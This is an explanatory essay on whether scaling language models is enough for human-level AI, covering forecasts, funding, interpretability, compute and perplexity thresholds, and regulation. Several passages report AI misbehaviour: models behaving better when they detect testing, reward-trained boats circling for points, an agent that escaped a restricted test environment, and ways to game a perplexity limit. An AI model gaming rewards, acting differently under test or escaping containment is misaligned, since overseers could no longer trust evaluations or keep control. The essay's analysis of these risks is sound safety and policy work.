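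Some of these alternatives have since merged with the approach they were supposed to replace. Developers now build groups of agents out of LLMs, and the Riemann proof combined an LLM with a symbolic proof checker. Supporters of scaling can take this as a sign that the current approach can incorporate good ideas from elsewhere. It is also a reason to fund those ideas, since the proof needed a checker that others had spent decades developing.

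### AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the goal itself. They identify six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People seem to agree on a goal when they mean different things by it.
- Vague concepts lead to poor experiments.
- Researchers present choices about values as technical ones.
- A goal can become popular through luck or money.
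- "General" lets developers postpone deciding what a system is for.
- Affected communities and other disciplines have little say.

OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, reporters revealed that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial definition instead, systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, a very profitable advertising system might meet the financial one without being general.

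Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with many specific goals, spread computing resources more evenly among them, and give more people a say in choosing them. They accept that keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better might fix some problems, but argue that a single goal for the whole field would still conflict with having many, and that the word "AGI" encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it.

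The reply works better against some of the traps than others. A precise test, such as Google DeepMind's profile of ten faculties, largely answers the complaint that nobody knows what AGI means, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much compute to devote to AGI instead of, say, medical diagnosis. The critics' proposal has a drawback too. If companies are trying to build AGI anyway, outsiders without a word for it and ways to measure it will find it harder to tell how close the companies are.

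Many researchers seem to want a different priority, though not necessarily a ban on the word "AGI". According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Someone could hold that view and still want AGI eventually.

### What outsiders need to know

Marcus objected to the lack of disclosure in OpenAI's October mathematics release. Unless a company explains how it trained a model, outsiders cannot tell whether scale or design produced the result.

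Suppose a company has a new training method and ten times its old budget. To separate their effects, it has to test four combinations. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old budget | 40 | 48 |
| Ten times the budget | 50 | 70 |

The new method alone adds 8 points and the larger budget alone adds 10, but together they add 30, so 12 points come from combining them. If the company publishes only its old score of 40 and its new score of 70, a supporter of scaling can credit the whole gain to the budget, and an advocate of new methods can credit it all to the method.

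Outsiders also need to know how many attempts the model made, which tools it used, how much people helped, and whether its training included similar problems. Making hundreds of attempts may be a good way to get a proof, but one success among them shows more about search than a correct answer on the first try would.

Missing details have already slowed this debate. Ord, for example, had to guess the scale of the compute axes in OpenAI's o1 charts. Critics of scaling withhold details too. Sutskever has ideas about why people generalise so well that he has not disclosed, so nobody else can test them.

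### Commercial secrets and misuse

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report left out the model's size, training compute and method, citing competition and safety, the two main reasons companies withhold such details. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars finding out which training method works, and a rival that reads about the method can avoid most of the failed attempts. If every company had to publish its methods, each would have less reason to look for new ones. Publishing also creates a safety risk, because details that help researchers reproduce a powerful model also help people who want one without safeguards.

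Both are good reasons to withhold a recipe, but they apply less to measurements. Publishing the four scores in the table would help settle an argument without revealing how the new method works. Rivals would still learn that the method becomes more valuable with a larger budget. Companies can sometimes accept this kind of disclosure, as Anthropic did when it published its models' pretraining losses.

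Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. Klinger and colleagues report that Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models, and that two of its leading ethics researchers lost their jobs after the dispute. They conclude that companies have strong incentives to play down the weaknesses of their systems. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a failure rate for safety or to protect its reputation. An independent auditor with access to the confidential details could check, and could publish the failure rate without revealing how the system was built.

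### Practices that both sides could accept

Researchers could write down their predictions before running an experiment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Herrmann and others, who distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas, from confirmatory research, which tests an idea stated beforehand. Herrmann and others think most machine-learning experiments are exploratory but that researchers present them as confirmatory. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a method, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team reports only that one, readers will mistake it for a real improvement. Had the team chosen one variant to test in advance, the chance of a false success would have been 5%.

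The same rule would help with claims about scaling. Before a large training run, a laboratory could state the loss and test scores it expected, and critics could name tasks they expected the model to fail. To keep its forecast confidential until the run ended, the laboratory could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the text beforehand and the text itself afterward, so that anyone could check that the two matched. A majority of those who answered the AAAI survey's questions on hype supported a public repository of predictions with regular checks. The report gives the figure as 59%, though its breakdown adds up to 69%.

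Laboratories could also report their failures, including attempts at rival methods. If a company tried capsule networks and gave up, other researchers would benefit from knowing whether the idea failed or the chips were too slow. Advocates of those methods would have to report their failures too, and say in advance what result would persuade them to stop.

Funders can support several approaches without believing that scaling will fail. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer who gives up 5% of a training budget increases the avoidable loss by less than 1%, so spending a small share on alternatives would do little harm to the main approach. Choosing the alternatives is harder. Klinger and colleagues warn that applicants know more than funders about the quality of their own work, that officials prefer whatever looks promising now, and that public budgets are small compared with those of technology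 companies. Funders could start with small grants and compare how quickly each method improves as its budget grows. A method that starts behind but improves faster would deserve a larger trial, regardless of its inventor's view of scaling.

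## What each view implies for the pace, funding and safety of AI development

People who think scaling is enough usually expect human-level AI sooner than their critics. Sarma and colleagues, who define human-level AI as AI that can do most economically valuable work, associate scaling maximalists with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Researchers who think a few targeted innovations are missing mostly expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Anyone unsure about scaling has to combine these forecasts.

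### How belief in scaling changes a forecast

Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if scaling is enough, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If q is the probability that scaling is enough, the overall chance is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

With even odds on scaling (q = 50%), the forecast is 50%. It falls to 35% if q is 25% and rises to 65% if q is 75%, so each ten-point change in q moves the forecast by six points.

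The forecast also depends on how quickly new methods might work. LeCun doesn't believe that scaling LLMs will produce human-level AI, but Sarma and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate that reaching human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer. Someone who shared that view might set q at zero and give new methods a 50% chance of success by 2035. That gives the same 50% as even odds on scaling, so we can't infer a person's view of scaling from the date they forecast.

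The formula leaves out the possibility that AI systems will find the missing ideas themselves. Marblestone pointed out to Transformer that a scaled-up LLM that can't keep learning after release might still be a good enough researcher to invent a system that can. Suppose that, if scaling isn't enough, AI systems have a 50% chance of finding the missing ideas in time, and that finding them would raise the chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 20% to 80%.

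| Chance that scaling is enough | Forecast if AI can't find the missing ideas | Forecast if AI has an even chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 25% | 35% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 75% | 65% | 73% |
| 90% | 74% | 77% |

Raising one's confidence in scaling from 25% to 75% now changes the forecast by 15 points instead of 30, so the dispute about scaling matters less to people who expect AI to become good at AI research.

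Marblestone doubts that this will happen soon, because LLMs would have to think outside the approach that produced them. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, compares an LLM to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and more weights but always has some holes. The unfamiliar construction in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against a strong version of this view.

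Inventing a learning method may still be harder than inventing a proof. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a learning method means training a model with it, and some methods show their value only in large models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If each new idea takes more work to find than the last, automated research might only maintain the present rate of progress.

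Human-level AI could arrive well before it changes most people's lives. Sarma and colleagues describe economic sceptics who accept that progress may be fast but expect regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of firms to delay its effects. Electricity, for example, took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Supporters of a faster transition reply that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike electricity, could help firms adopt it.

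### Where the money goes

Investors have put far more money into computing infrastructure than into companies looking for another route. Transformer reports what four of those companies raised in 2026:

- AMI Labs, LeCun's world-model company: more than $1 billion
- Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's reinforcement learning company: more than $1 billion
- World Labs, which also builds world models: $1 billion
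- Unreasonable Labs, which combines LLMs with symbols: $13.5 million

Together, the four companies raised a little over $3 billion. By comparison, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were already spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure in 2025. At that rate, they spend $3 billion in less than four days, and the amount Unreasonable Labs raised in about 24 minutes.

This comparison exaggerates the difference in support for the two approaches. Data centres also serve paying customers, and the same chips can train a world model or an agent that learns from reward. Large companies pay for alternatives too. OpenAI, for example, has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures.

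But funding also varies widely among the alternatives. The three companies that raised about $1 billion each want to train networks in a different way, while Unreasonable Labs, which draws on cognitive science, received less than half a percent of the total. Its early results aren't yet strong evidence that it should get more funding. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice like the scales on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar answer, possibly because scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades.

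The amount spent on scaling isn't independent evidence that it will work. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions, and a company may keep spending mainly because it fears what would happen if a rival succeeded first.

Critics of scaling think companies are wasting money on data centres for a method that will level off. Chips lose value quickly, so a company that bought too many couldn't recover most of the money. Supporters worry more about wasting researchers' time. If Sutton is right, a team could spend ten years building knowledge into a system, only for a larger general-purpose network to learn the same things from data. Supporters also worry about delay, because scientists waiting for a better model miss the discoveries it could have made possible in the meantime.

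In *Should the AI Race Be About Bigger Models*, Chaudhri (2025) asks what America's "Plan B" would be if the scaling hypothesis is false. Chaudhri proposes building a program that contains the concepts children learn in each school year, starting with the youngest children. Experts would then question the program at length to test whether it could draw the right conclusions, and developers would use it in practical work such as teaching tools.

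Cyc, a similar project begun in the 1980s, built a huge hand-written store of general knowledge. According to Sarma and colleagues, it received about $500 million over a decade without producing human-level AI. Chaudhri's version would at least allow an early test. If a program with all the concepts of the first school year couldn't answer a six-year-old's questions, funders could stop before paying to add the second year's concepts.

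### Building systems that nobody can explain

Developers can't fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so they judge its safety mainly by its behaviour. Behavioural tests can miss a shortcut, as they did with the network that associated rulers with malignant skin lesions. They can also be misleading if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. If researchers could fully explain a model, they might find a dangerous tendency before it affected anyone.

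In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that the team studying the inner workings of Anthropic's models would move away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, but the team was making progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it uses on these tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

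People who want to understand minds before building them can take this as a sign that AI systems have become capable faster than researchers have learned to explain them. Supporters of the current approach can reply that partial tools may be enough, just as a smoke alarm is useful to someone who knows nothing about combustion. Imperfect monitors can also be combined. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but monitors that read the same network may well miss the same actions.

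The monitors will also have to work on stronger models. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking a model's intentions to become less effective as text prediction improves. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

Systems with explicit symbols would be easier to inspect, but only in part. In the refund system described earlier, an auditor could read the 30-day rule and confirm that the program applied it. The auditor still couldn't see how the neural network picked the return date out of a customer's email, and a mistake could occur there.

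### Human text and learning from reward

Marblestone argues that LLMs may be safer than systems modelled on the brain. LLMs learn from an enormous sample of human writing and seem to pick up the values people express in it. Marblestone told Transformer that these values average out to something close enough to decency that developers can adjust it. An agent that learns only from reward doesn't start with these values, and it may earn the reward in a way its designers never intended.

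OpenAI saw this in an early experiment with a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the agents to finish the race, but the game also gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the agents drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. If finishing earned 1,000 points and each ten-second loop earned 60, for example, a boat that circled for five minutes would collect 1,800 points without finishing. Similarly, a hospital system that earned reward for every patient discharged might learn to send people home too early.

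If Marblestone is right, Silver's plan to use no human data would remove a useful source of safety along with whatever limits human data imposes. Silver and Sutton partly answered this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, suggesting that developers could adjust an agent's reward in response to signs of human concern. That might work for the boats, because anyone watching could see the problem. It would be less reliable in a hospital, where the harm might appear only weeks later.

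Marblestone's argument also applies less to current LLMs than to earlier ones, because developers now add so much reinforcement learning, which can teach a model bad behaviour even if human text gave it a good start. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan thinks this stage may carry a greater risk that a model will behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

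Continual learning would also make either kind of system harder to test. A developer can test a model with fixed weights before release and know that customers will get the same model. An agent that learned for months from its users could acquire abilities or habits that nobody had tested for. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would therefore need repeated tests after release, and so would an LLM that learned continually.

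### Why compute thresholds depend on scaling

Some laws set extra rules for models trained with a large amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Compute is convenient for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test the model. A high threshold also exempts small developers. But a compute threshold identifies the most capable models only if capability closely follows compute, as it would if developers kept the same methods and trained larger models.

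If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two thirds each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ a little over two years from now. To keep covering the same level of capability, a government would have to lower its compute threshold by two thirds every year.

According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, could fall below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

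A new method that learned from as little experience as people need could weaken the thresholds much more, because a very capable system might then be trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act partly allows for this. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it first has to find out what the model can do.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better algorithms and data lower perplexity, as extra compute does, so a limit on it would cover improvements that a compute threshold misses. Tenobrus, a commentator from METR whom Mowshowitz quotes, considered perplexity a much better measure than compute for this reason.

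Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made the idea part of a broader proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Where the first limit falls should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

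Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules, because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Their proposal doesn't give a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

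Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per piece. If two models have the same total loss of 1,170 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,300 pieces and the other into 1,800, their average losses per piece are 0.90 and 0.65. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text.

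### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the attempt to agree on shared measures in December but saw three problems with a limit on pretraining loss. Such a limit doesn't account for what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, not the most.

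In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability rose by 6.9 points a year at fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. At that slower rate, a 20-point gain that normally takes 18 months would take nearly three years. Companies might shorten this delay by moving more of their effort into reinforcement learning, and the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models.

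Developers could also cheat by raising a model's measured loss without making it less capable. Ivanov notes that a model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity, yet it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to reduce every probability by a tenth and assign the remainder to a symbol that never occurs. With natural logarithms, this raises the loss by −log 0.9, or about 0.105, which would turn a score of 0.69 into nearly 0.80. Software could then ignore the extra symbol, leaving the model as useful as before. An auditor would probably catch this, but changes to the training data could be harder to detect.

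Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Marblestone's argument raises a similar worry, because with more reinforcement learning a model would get less of its behaviour from human text and more from reward.

This disagreement about regulation follows from the disagreement about what makes models capable. If most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction, as Pachocki believes, a limit on prediction should restrain the model fairly well. The limit becomes less effective as reinforcement learning contributes more, and it could be even less effective on an agent like Silver's, which might never learn to predict text.

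Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. Faisal links this to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new, more advanced model for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of similar concerns.

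Nobody can measure Kaplan's capability score until the model exists. Compute and predicted loss give an earlier warning, so regulators could use them to decide which models to examine closely during training, then use test results to decide what the developer may do with the finished model.

### Policies that make sense under all three views

Governments can justify some spending on AI safety without settling the argument about scaling. For example, an office for testing AI systems might cost $100 million and prevent $1 billion of damage if human-level AI arrived by 2035. The expected saving would be $350 million if the chance of that were 35%, and $650 million if it were 65%, so the office would be worth its cost in both cases. A $500 million programme with the same benefit would be worthwhile only at the higher probability, so a government would have to take a view on scaling before paying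 for it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with policies that are useful on any timeline, such as the testing office. Their list for governments includes technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. None of these depends on a particular AI architecture. Examiners who can test whether an LLM can plan a cyberattack could adapt their tests to a neurosymbolic system or an agent trained with reinforcement learning.

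Those examiners need access to models before release, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as a system has it. 机器之心 counts three unreleased models on the charts that Anthropic published in December. The newest, from November, scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable released model, and a government that tested only public products would have missed it.

Sarma and colleagues think governments should support research continuously, regardless of when they expect human-level AI, because training researchers and building laboratories takes years. Governments can expand help for displaced workers when jobs disappear, but they need to prepare the laws and retraining programmes in advance.

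They also warn against using the possibility of disaster to justify unlimited precaution. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones and prevent useful research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. A strict compute limit would be especially hard to defend to someone who thinks scaling will soon stall, since it would restrict research without preventing much danger.

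Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research or completing software projects that take people several weeks. Such evidence would prompt a review rather than an automatic response, because it is hard to know beforehand what a threshold will mean. Altman and Brockman's limits would be stricter, since a developer couldn't proceed until it had shown that its safeguards worked. Strict limits make more sense for a dangerous system than for a retraining programme, which a government can correct later if it gets the timing wrong.

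If human-level AI arrives within the next few years, many of these preparations won't be ready. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise starting immediately with measures that governments and companies can take quickly. Giving outside examiners access to unreleased models is a good candidate, because it requires no new institution and would be useful whether the next advance came from a larger LLM or an untried method.
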